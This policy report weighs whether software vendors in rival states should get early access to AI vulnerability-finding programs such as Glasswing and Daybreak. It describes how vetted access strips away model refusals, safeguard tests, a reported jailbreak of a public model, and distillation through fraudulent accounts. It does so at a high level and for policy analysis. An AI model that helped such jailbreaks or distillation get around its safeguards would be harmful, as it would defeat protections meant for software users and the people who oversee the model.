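# Should Early Access to AI Security Tools Include Software Vendors in Rival States?

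## Early access to AI that finds software flaws, and who gets it

In an early-access program, an AI company gives approved defenders a model with strong hacking skills, or a version that refuses fewer security requests, before or instead of releasing it to the public. Two programs matter most in late 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, started Project Glasswing in April and has since made it part of a wider scheme. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs Daybreak. Both are meant to let the people responsible for important software find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools.

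Companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot join either one. In this report, a "rival state" is a country that the US government treats as an adversary, as it does these four. But software and devices from rival states, especially Chinese routers and cameras, also run in homes and offices across the rest of the world. Whether their makers should get the same head start is therefore a question about security as much as diplomacy, and the answer depends on what happens to a flaw between the day someone finds it and the day it stops being dangerous.

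### From discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or a device that an attacker can use. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the center of Glasswing, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to Anthropic's announcement of the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for tight security, and it runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely.

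At that moment the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch yet exists. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. Anthropic uses "zero-day" a little more narrowly, for flaws that the developers do not yet know about. A flaw can stay unpatched for months after the developers learn of it, and during that time everyone who knows the details has information an attacker would want.

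Whoever finds a flaw first has to show that it is real, usually with proof-of-concept code, a working program that exploits the flaw under controlled conditions. For the OpenBSD flaw, that would be a program that connects to a test machine and crashes it. Developers like to receive such code because it settles arguments about whether a report is a false alarm, and because they can run it again after the repair to check whether the repair worked. The code is also the most dangerous part of the report, since with small changes it may work on somebody else's machine.

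The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developers privately and publishes only after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw this way, and the project's maintainers patched it before the details appeared. Maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. For commercial products, the report goes to the vendor, the company that makes the product and can issue official fixes. Where no fix was ready, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a number in the CVE system, an international catalog of known vulnerabilities.

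A published patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that this usually takes weeks to months. Attackers can exploit the delay, because comparing the old code with the new shows them roughly where the weakness was. Security companies can reduce the risk by blocking likely attacks at the edge of a network while the fix spreads. A cheap home router that nobody updates may stay vulnerable indefinitely.

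### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

A search for software flaws shows where a flaw is in the code and how to exploit it, whoever runs the search. Whether this leads to a patch or a break-in depends on who reads the results.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares what the company's models will do at three levels of access. When asked for a working exploit of a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites, the ordinary GPT-5.5 model refused and offered a harmless scanner instead. The same model with approved access wrote a deliberately vulnerable server and a script that attacked it. When asked to run the attack against a live target, the approved version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a small group of partners, built the attack and broke into a test service. An intruder could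 have typed the same requests as a security team checking its own repairs. OpenAI trained the Cyber variant mainly to refuse less and did not aim to make it much more skilled than the ordinary model.

Anthropic ran 50 trials of multi-stage attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. At the lowest approved level, they blocked 46 of the 50. One level up, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same rate as with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Approval therefore removes refusals without making the model more capable. For Anthropic's Mythos models, it also gives access to a product that the public cannot use.

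Early access gives defenders time. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Glasswing let them find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. On June 2, the company expected many other AI developers to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, or as early as December 2026. Just Security sees the larger change in exploitation. Attackers have historically used only 5 or 6 percent of discovered flaws, partly because turning a flaw into a working attack took expert labor, and Mythos can do that work by itself, possibly within minutes or hours. If so, defenders may no longer be able to count on most flaws going unused, and a vendor that starts looking for flaws only when everyone else can has lost most of the benefit.

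The head start is useful only if the flaws are then fixed, and so far few have been. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into Glasswing, the researcher Patrick Garrity could count only 217 fixed vulnerabilities.

### Project Glasswing and the program that absorbed it

Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7, 2026 with eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

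Demand for early access far exceeded supply. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organizations spent two months lobbying for a place. The US government reportedly resisted a plan to add about 70 members, but on June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had hardly covered.

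Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is the closest thing to a published admission rule. All the partners had code on which a successful attack "could be catastrophic", and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This figure isn't a strict threshold, because it doesn't apply to every partner, and the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic estimated it. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Still, Anthropic fairly clearly gives places first to organizations whose code the most people depend on.

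The Financial Times named fourteen of the countries, and *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* repeats the list. It includes Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but no rival state. Some members are public bodies. The Financial Times also reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

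Growth after June is harder to measure. Later that month, a US export-control order suspended access to Mythos 5, the successor model, until the government allowed its release to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). In August, Anthropic wrote that it was still expanding Glasswing with the US government but gave no number. It reported at least 129,000 verified findings from partners between April and July.

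On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams fewer refusals on its less powerful models. The merged program has three tiers. Glasswing's members moved into the top one, Specialized Access, where Anthropic examines every new applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic's current help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, reserves that tier for teams authorized to attack-test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks, and directs most defenders of critical infrastructure to the lowest tier. Even the lowest tier now includes Mythos models, so a vendor that wants to scan its own products may no longer need what Glasswing offered in April. To join that tier, a vendor needs a verified identity, a description of its security work and a few security controls.

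Where an organization operates also affects whether it gets access. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning an organization down, including its legal and regulatory environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and the risk that someone compels access to it. By December the page no longer carried that list, though nothing suggests that the policy changed. None of the reasons names a country, but a company in a state that can order it to hand over what it knows would have trouble with at least two of them.

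### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, the scheme behind the React demonstration. OpenAI now uses the name for a suite of security products. Within that suite, Daybreak Trusted Access reduces refusals for approved users. It has a Blue tier for everyday defensive work and a Red tier for authorized attack testing and research into new flaws. Only Red reduces refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

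| Program and tier | Work it covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organizations, including government testing teams |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, after a review with the US government; former Glasswing members |
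| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals aged 18 or over, enterprises, governments |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Approved businesses and enterprises; individuals only by exception |

OpenAI decides who gets access based on identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. Country of residence is not a listed criterion, although "risk considerations" could include it.

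In practice, residence matters before any of those factors. Both companies publish lists of the countries where people may use their products, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An engineer at a camera maker in Hangzhou therefore has no permitted account from which to apply to Daybreak.

### A criterion that some excluded companies would meet

If Anthropic's description of its partners were the only rule, several vendors in rival states would seem at least as eligible as some members in friendly states, based on how many people depend on their code. WeChat, the messaging and payment app of the Chinese company Tencent, has more than a billion users, so a successful attack on its code could clearly affect more than 100 million people. Hikvision, also Chinese, is one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras and sells them in many countries. Some Russian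 software companies might also have a case, though fewer people depend on their code. The regional rules exclude these vendors anyway.

The mismatch arises because the program has two purposes. Glasswing's announcement says the program protects the "world's most critical software", which belongs to no country in particular. It also names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Choosing vendors by how many people depend on their software serves the first purpose, and choosing them by region serves the second. Both criteria favor including Microsoft and Cisco. They conflict for Hikvision, because its customers include people the program is meant to protect, and its home government is one the program is meant to guard against.

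Just Security argues that excluded companies will stay exposed to Mythos-quality attacks whenever such models spread, unless they buy more of their software and services from companies inside the programs. That somewhat overstates their isolation. When a Glasswing partner repairs the Linux kernel (the core of the system that runs most servers) or FFmpeg (a free video tool built into countless products), the repair is public, and a Chinese manufacturer can copy it into its own devices. The remaining gap is in the private code that the manufacturer wrote itself. Outsiders can examine that code only through the finished product, and only the manufacturer can ship an official fix.

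People also disagree about who should settle such a conflict. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April article on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie call it sensible to start with the largest vendors of widely used software, who can then patch before adversaries catch up, but they object that a private company is deciding alone whose infrastructure gets defended first. The US government has since taken a formal role in deciding who is admitted to Anthropic's top tier, which answers the objection better for Americans than for people in other countries.

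### Vendors, maintainers and state agencies

"Include China" or "exclude Russia" could mean giving a model to quite different people, and the case for each is different.

A vendor has the most to offer because it holds its product's private source code, understands how the product works, and controls the official updates that carry repairs to every customer. That knowledge matters more for older embedded systems and industrial equipment, where Schneier and Lie expect a model to do worst without expert help because such systems resemble little in its training data. But a vendor also answers to its own government. Rules that China adopted in 2021 require vendors to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery, so a model that helps a Chinese vendor find flaws may also give the state those flaws before they are patched. No technical barrier stops a vendor from using the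 model on other companies' products, either. The programs' terms forbid testing other people's systems without permission, and Anthropic retains most users' data to watch for misuse, but a company beyond the reach of American courts has less to fear from breaking those terms than an American company does.

An open-source maintainer in Moscow or Shenzhen may look after code that runs inside American hospitals, and may be one of very few people who know it well. Because the code is public, anyone can scan it and propose a repair, so the project can benefit from the AI even if the maintainer never uses it. Anthropic (2026) has offered open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models since October 8. But the maintainer has to receive the report before the public does, which means that someone living under a rival government knows about the flaw before it is fixed. Excluding maintainers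 from the model therefore does fairly little harm, but excluding them from the reports is far more serious, because in many projects nobody else has the authority to accept the fix.

Early access is hardest to justify for state agencies. The most likely candidate is a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles incidents and passes on flaw reports. A CERT can warn hospitals and power companies and press them to install a patch, but it usually cannot write one for a vendor's product. It also belongs to the same government as the country's military and intelligence hackers, and outsiders have no good way to check what they share with each other. On its October page, Anthropic promised extra caution toward any organization that mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, with no exception for friendly countries. Both companies accept applications from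 governments, so the objection to a Chinese or Russian agency is to the particular government it serves.

A policy could therefore treat the three differently. It could also separate access to the model from access to its findings, as Anthropic does in its own products. Anthropic wrote in August that the riskiest situation is one in which a user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a suggested patch.

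People take four positions on these choices. Some would keep vendors, maintainers and agencies in rival states out of early-access programs, because whatever they learn may reach governments that attack other countries' networks. Others would admit vendors whose products are used worldwide, because an unpatched router endangers its owner wherever its maker is based. Supporters of the notify-only approach would have someone else scan the foreign software with the AI and send the vendor the findings, but not give the vendor access to the AI. A fourth group would decide country by country, based on each state's laws, conduct and relations with the United States.

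## The case for keeping firms and agencies in rival states out

Anthropic has set out the argument for exclusion at length, and published part of that argument before Glasswing existed. It worries that a company in China or Russia might have to hand over what the AI finds, might use the AI to attack other people's software, or might help a rival lab copy the model. These risks are separate, so a safeguard against one, such as a cap on how much a vendor can use the model, may not reduce the others.

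### What a government can demand

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies controlled by authoritarian states face laws that "can compel them to share data, cooperate with intelligence services" or take other harmful actions. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anthropic adds that such companies find it hard to resist these demands, wherever they operate and whatever the people inside them prefer.

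That last point is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if nobody at the vendor means any harm. If an engineer at a Chinese camera maker uses the AI only on the company's own firmware, the software built into a device, and finds twenty serious flaws, the company has a list of ways to break into cameras in other countries until the repairs reach customers. An intelligence service could demand the list, and the 48-hour rule already requires the company to report such flaws to a ministry. The service could also demand to use the company's account, though it could not get the model itself, which stays on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could close the account but could not take back the findings.

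A rival state doesn't need to compel its own agencies to hand over software flaws. The risk of giving a company access depends largely on how often officials use their powers to collect flaws, which can't be determined from the text of a law.

### A tool that works on everyone's code

A model that can find flaws in a vendor's products can also find them in other companies' products, even if no government demands anything. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, imagines that a Chinese lab had reached the level of Mythos Preview before an American one. In that scenario, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system able to "autonomously discover and chain software vulnerabilities", and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Chaining vulnerabilities means combining several flaws, each perhaps minor, into one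 working break-in.

The paper describes a model that China controls. A Chinese vendor with an account would have less freedom, because Anthropic could refuse requests and watch for abuse. But even honest use of the account would produce knowledge about other people's systems. Home router firmware usually consists of the vendor's own code on top of the Linux kernel and free libraries, so a vendor that scans only what it ships also scans code that runs in its competitors' routers and in hospital servers. The programs' terms can hardly forbid a company from examining its own product.

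According to the same paper, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to help fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Because Firefox's code is public, a foreign vendor with access to the model could have searched it in much the same way and kept the results to itself.

This argument depends on how much better the American models are than whatever the vendor's government can already use. If Chinese intelligence had a comparable model of its own, it would gain little from using an American one through a camera maker's account.

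### Copying the model through its answers

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger AI model many tasks, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab doesn't need the stronger model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For security work, the useful records would include which parts of a program the stronger model examined, which possible flaws it tested, and how it turned a flaw into an exploit.

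Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for large-scale distillation, and says they have reached near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost. Its 2026 paper cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who said that labs in China use distillation to avoid investing in data pipelines. Anthropic also accuses the labs of using American models as research assistants to speed up their AI development. Access to a model that the public can't use would help the labs do both.

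The distillation argument supports keeping out companies with AI labs, but it is a good deal weaker for other software vendors. Tencent and Alibaba sell widely used software and also train their own AI models, so they have an obvious use for the outputs from a security team's account. A firm that makes only routers has less reason to distill anything. It could pass its records to a lab, but scanning a few products produces far fewer examples than thousands of accounts do, and Anthropic could cap the volume. The paper itself notes that distillation still takes a minimum amount of computing power.

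Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the labs it accuses are its competitors. Its 2025 announcement lists competition with American and allied technology companies among the dangers of distillation. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article, challenges a different premise, that the contest with China will be decided within about two years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company's later paper puts it in 2028. If the predicted date keeps moving back, denying China a few months of progress may be worth less than Anthropic assumes. This criticism applies less to the case for protecting a head start in patching, because a few months can be long enough to install the repairs.

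### Anthropic's ownership rule

Before September 2025, Anthropic's regional ban depended mainly on where a customer was. Some Chinese companies got around it through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On September 4 Anthropic extended the ban to any organization whose ownership subjects it to control from a country where Claude isn't available, wherever the organization operates. This includes any entity in which companies headquartered in such countries own more than 50 percent, "directly or indirectly".

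Anthropic's stated reasons for barring companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were legal compulsion, distillation (training other models on Claude's outputs), and the danger that subsidiaries would use Claude to build things for hostile militaries and intelligence services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) confirms that the rule covers Chinese companies' overseas operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could be affected.

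RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Anthropic's rule cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", at a time when investors valued the company at $183 billion. A lawyer quoted in the same report called the rule the first formal ban of its kind. The rule covers all of Anthropic's services, so a company it excludes can't have an ordinary Claude account, let alone a place in an early-access program.

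Three companies show how the rule works in practice.

Hikvision, the camera maker, has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so the older geographical ban already covered it. The ownership rule extends the ban to its foreign subsidiaries, so an engineer in a Hikvision office in Europe can't get an account either.

KUKA makes industrial robots used in car factories in many countries. It has its headquarters in Augsburg and is subject to German law, but it fails the test because the Chinese appliance maker Midea owns it. The argument for excluding it is that Beijing can put pressure on Midea, and Midea can give orders to KUKA. That is plausible, but the rule doesn't take safeguards into account. KUKA would fail even if it gave its security team separate computers and forbade the team to share unpatched flaws with Midea.

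TP-Link Systems, a home router maker headquartered in California, says that it has separated from the Chinese company TP-Link Technologies and that its founder's family owns it. If so, it passes the 50 percent test because no Chinese company holds a majority stake. Yet US agencies have investigated it over suspected links to China, and any staff or suppliers it has there would be subject to Chinese law regardless of who owns the company. Anthropic could still reject it under the broader wording about control or when vetting applicants, but would then be relying on its own judgment rather than the ownership threshold.

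The test is therefore harder on a German manufacturer than on a Californian one, even though the Californian one worries American officials more. Mixed ownership also complicates the test. A joint venture split exactly in half passes, because the threshold is *more* than 50 percent. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60 percent of a German software firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36 percent, so the firm passes. It fails if control is traced up the chain, because the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which method the company uses.

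The rule also doesn't stop companies that lie. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude had "quietly flourished" in China because businesses there, including big technology firms, got around the restrictions. Anthropic then began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a live photo of themselves. The same week, one founder in Beijing lost access to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An early-access program examines applicants more closely, so they should find it harder to maintain a false identity, though hiding an owner may be no harder.

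### A refused request in Singapore

In April 2026, soon after Glasswing began, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. The meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial exchange that often prepares for formal talks, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organization. The White House National Security Council was alarmed, and US officials told The New York Times, which first reported the story, that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarizes the Times report.

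If the officials are right, the Chinese government wanted Mythos, but the request doesn't show whether it planned to attack foreign networks or feared being attacked with the model. Later reporting fits the second motive at least as well as the first. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. The motive matters little to supporters of exclusion, because the same model could be used for attack or defense.

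### Did a China-linked group reach Mythos?

Two months later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, on the news site Semafor, that the US issued its June 12 export-control order partly because it suspected someone connected with China already had access to the model. The report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Semafor could not establish which organization had used the model, how it gained access, or how the White House found out.

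The administration gave a different explanation in public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed a jailbreak that got around the safeguards of Fable 5, the version of the model that Anthropic had just released to the public. He said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also noted that the evidence for the suspicion was unclear.

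WIRED then reported that US officials were worried about SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier with access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to The Decoder's summary, *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials and triggered Anthropic*. The White House told Anthropic to end the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom was among the organizations that joined in early June, and it lost access days before the export order, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's reply to Semafor, which covered only the talks about the jailbreak and the order.

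SK Telecom denied having any connections to China, but its parent, SK Group, has large business interests there and held a stake in China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, until 2009. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post account that explains some of the officials' anger. Anthropic had submitted 111 organizations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling the authorities, and officials came across the Korean carrier while checking the additions.

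SK Telecom, a South Korean company, used Mythos, and American officials distrusted the company. Nobody has published evidence that the model, or anything it found, reached China. *China linked entity obtained Mythos access*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the probability that a substantively China-linked entity had meaningful access before the order at roughly 20 percent. That estimate is a judgment based on public reporting, not new evidence. FutureSearch considers SK Telecom's access nearly certain but doubts that the company is China-linked in any sense that matters for leaks.

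The episode is weak evidence that early access leaks to China, and stronger evidence that even people who favor exclusion don't judge companies by ownership alone. SK Telecom passed Anthropic's checks but failed the government's, apparently because of its group's business ties. Applied consistently, that standard would count against many companies that nobody proposes to exclude, such as Apple, a Glasswing launch partner that also does a great deal of business in China.

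### Objections and replies

Critics of exclusion can point out that Anthropic can monitor its customers. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so a camera maker would stand out if it suddenly began analyzing Cisco's firmware or sent millions of prompts. The SK Telecom case shows that Anthropic can cut off a partner quickly. Monitoring seems a fairly good answer to distillation, because one vetted account is much easier to watch than thousands of fake ones. It works less well when a government compels a vendor to share its findings. Once the vendor has a legitimate report on its own product, an employee can hand it to an official in person without leaving a trace in Anthropic's logs.

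Another complaint is that nationality is a poor guide to intent. In an extreme case, the June order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those working at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including American defenders. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, according to 김 (2026), in *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제*.

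Supporters of exclusion can answer that Anthropic's rule concerns legal control, not anyone's intentions, and doesn't bar a Chinese citizen who works for a Canadian bank. This is a good reply to the charge of prejudice, but it also commits them to a more careful test than they now use. If the danger is what a government can compel a company to do, then the location of the company's engineers, records and assets matters as well as who owns it. Under such a test, KUKA might be admitted with conditions, while TP-Link Systems would face harder questions.

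Exclusion is hardest to defend to the vendor's customers abroad. A shopkeeper in Brazil with a Hikvision camera has done nothing to deserve a less secure device, and may not know who made it. Millions of cheap devices like this will stay in use for years, even if a ministry with a budget can reasonably be told to buy another brand. The better argument for exclusion is that admitting the vendor could leave the shopkeeper worse off. The AI would produce a list of new ways to break into the camera, and the Chinese state might read it before the flaws were fixed. Whether the shopkeeper benefits depends on how many of the flaws leak and whether the vendor can get its fixes installed before anyone exploits them.

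## The case for letting in vendors whose software is used worldwide

Supporters of inclusion point to the people harmed when a vendor's products are hacked abroad. When somebody breaks into a shopkeeper's camera in Brazil, the shopkeeper bears the loss, and the manufacturer in Hangzhou may never hear of it. Criminals also gather hacked cameras and routers into botnets, networks of hijacked devices that can knock websites offline or hide where an attack comes from, so the same camera may be used in an attack on a hospital in Ohio. Supporters argue that if only the manufacturer can repair the camera, giving the manufacturer early access protects foreign users more than giving it to anyone else.

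### Why the repair depends on the vendor

Suppose the flaw is in the camera's login page. To repair it, an engineer edits the source code, the text that programmers write. A build system, which is a set of tools and settings, then turns that code into new firmware, a file the device can run, for every affected model. A manufacturer may use the same login page in dozens of models with different chips. Finally, the vendor signs each file with a secret cryptographic key. Many devices refuse any update without that signature.

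An outsider with an excellent AI model still lacks the vendor's source code, build system and signing key. The outsider can study the finished firmware, find the flaw and even work out a fix, but the camera will reject the corrected file. Owners can put the camera behind a firewall, and owners of some routers can replace the firmware with a free alternative such as OpenWrt, but few shopkeepers will do either.

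The vendor has to learn about the flaw, but it may not need the AI itself, because somebody else could scan the firmware and send a report. The case for access therefore also assumes that the model works much better with the private source code and the vendor's engineers at hand. This is plausible, because turning source code into firmware removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, so a model that sees only the firmware has to reconstruct what the program was supposed to do. Inside the company, the model could read the source code, look for the same mistake in other products, draft a fix and run the vendor's own tests on it.

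After seven months of Glasswing, outsiders could count few fixed vulnerabilities, so help with repairs may be worth more than help with discovery. But that record should also worry supporters of inclusion, because if rich American companies struggle to fix what the model finds, a maker of cheap routers could build up a long list of unrepaired flaws.

### Who defends this in print

Eoyang, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, comes close to this position in *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Eoyang argues that products from every country have flaws, and that customers in India, Europe and elsewhere will find those flaws themselves once models like Mythos are widely available. In Eoyang's view, buyers should then judge a manufacturer by how it handles flaws instead of where it is based, and broad American import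 bans would raise costs with no real gain in security. Eoyang therefore agrees that users everywhere depend on the vendor's repairs, but expects Chinese vendors to respond to what other people find and doesn't propose giving them the model early. Eoyang also warns that China undermines customers' trust by requiring flaws to be reported to the government first.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, object that Chinese vendors are "completely excluded" from Glasswing and have to find and patch flaws on their own, which costs more and leaves systems exposed for longer. They are mainly concerned about China's own banks, power companies and hospitals, not camera owners abroad. In the translated passages, they do not ask for Chinese vendors to be admitted.

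A larger group wants Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI risks in general. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* lists the columnist Thomas Friedman, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, and the former American diplomat David Meale. It also lists the professors S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who call for putting AI risk reduction at the top of the two countries' agenda in response to Mythos. Someone could agree with all of them and still oppose giving a router maker in Shenzhen access to Mythos. Eoyang's premises and IDC's complaint together imply full access, but neither Eoyang nor IDC draws that conclusion.

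### Fairness and fear

Founder Park, a Chinese publication for startup founders, made the fairness objection through satire. In its account, also translated by ChinaTalk, Anthropic announces that evil organizations will soon have AI that can break into anything, then protects customers in order of how much they pay and how closely their values match its own. The satire exaggerates the role of payment, since Anthropic gave its first partners free credits. The underlying complaint is that people who depend on a piece of software have no say in whether its maker qualifies for early access.

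A Chinese security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an saw the program differently, telling a Chinese technology outlet that it made sense to let big companies check their own systems first because a model like Mythos makes attacks much easier for amateurs. One can accept that reasoning and still object to which companies were included. A delay for nearly everyone is easier to justify than one that depends on nationality, especially to a patient in a Chinese hospital who had no part in any government's hacking.

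The stability argument concerns how a rival government would react to being shut out. Just Security predicts that China and Russia will fear that the United States and its allies will use the most advanced models to attack them while they lack access, and some officials in Beijing reportedly have that fear already. Even a purely defensive program could look to Beijing like preparation for war, because a country that repairs its own networks while its opponent's stay vulnerable has less to fear from retaliation. Just Security predicts that this fear will push Chinese AI companies to catch up by any means available.

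Admitting a few vendors would calm that fear only a little. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that China should assume American intelligence will use the best models it can get to hack China, whatever Washington promises. He thinks Americans should assume the same about China's Ministry of State Security. Giving Hikvision a Mythos account would make its cameras safer without changing what either country's intelligence services do. It could also reduce Washington's leverage somewhat, since being shut out gives China a reason to negotiate, according to Just Security.

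A reciprocal promise would address the fear more directly. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model is far ahead of existing ones, with Beijing promising the same restraint if a Chinese model takes the lead. This gives Americans a selfish reason to share access now, because if a Chinese lab someday has the best model for finding software flaws, Microsoft and Cisco will want to check their products before China's hackers do. But Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects the first users of a Chinese equivalent of Glasswing to be Chinese agencies, power grids and oil companies. The case for reciprocity depends on whether Beijing would also give foreign companies early access, which nobody has tested.

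### What the 2026 talks covered

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 (Geopolitechs, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*). In May 2026, a month after Glasswing began, they agreed at a summit in Beijing to start a new round. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw an intelligence benefit in the new talks, which would give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses.

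China's commerce ministry said the new round began in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In a November 10 speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share methods for testing advanced models and to let either side alert the other directly (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

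A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what counts as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

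Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterward that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The press accounts of these meetings don't mention exchanging information about software flaws or giving Chinese vendors early access. Bessent, an American negotiator who calls Chinese models a cyber threat, seems unlikely to offer either soon.

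Specialists on both sides see a shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research center in Beijing, calls AI-enabled cyber risks a logical place to start. It suggests taking measures to prevent incidents at critical infrastructure and listing facilities that deserve special protection. Sheehan also sees the most room for agreement on threats from non-state actors, and thinks the United States could teach China how to test models for dangerous abilities without making those models stronger.

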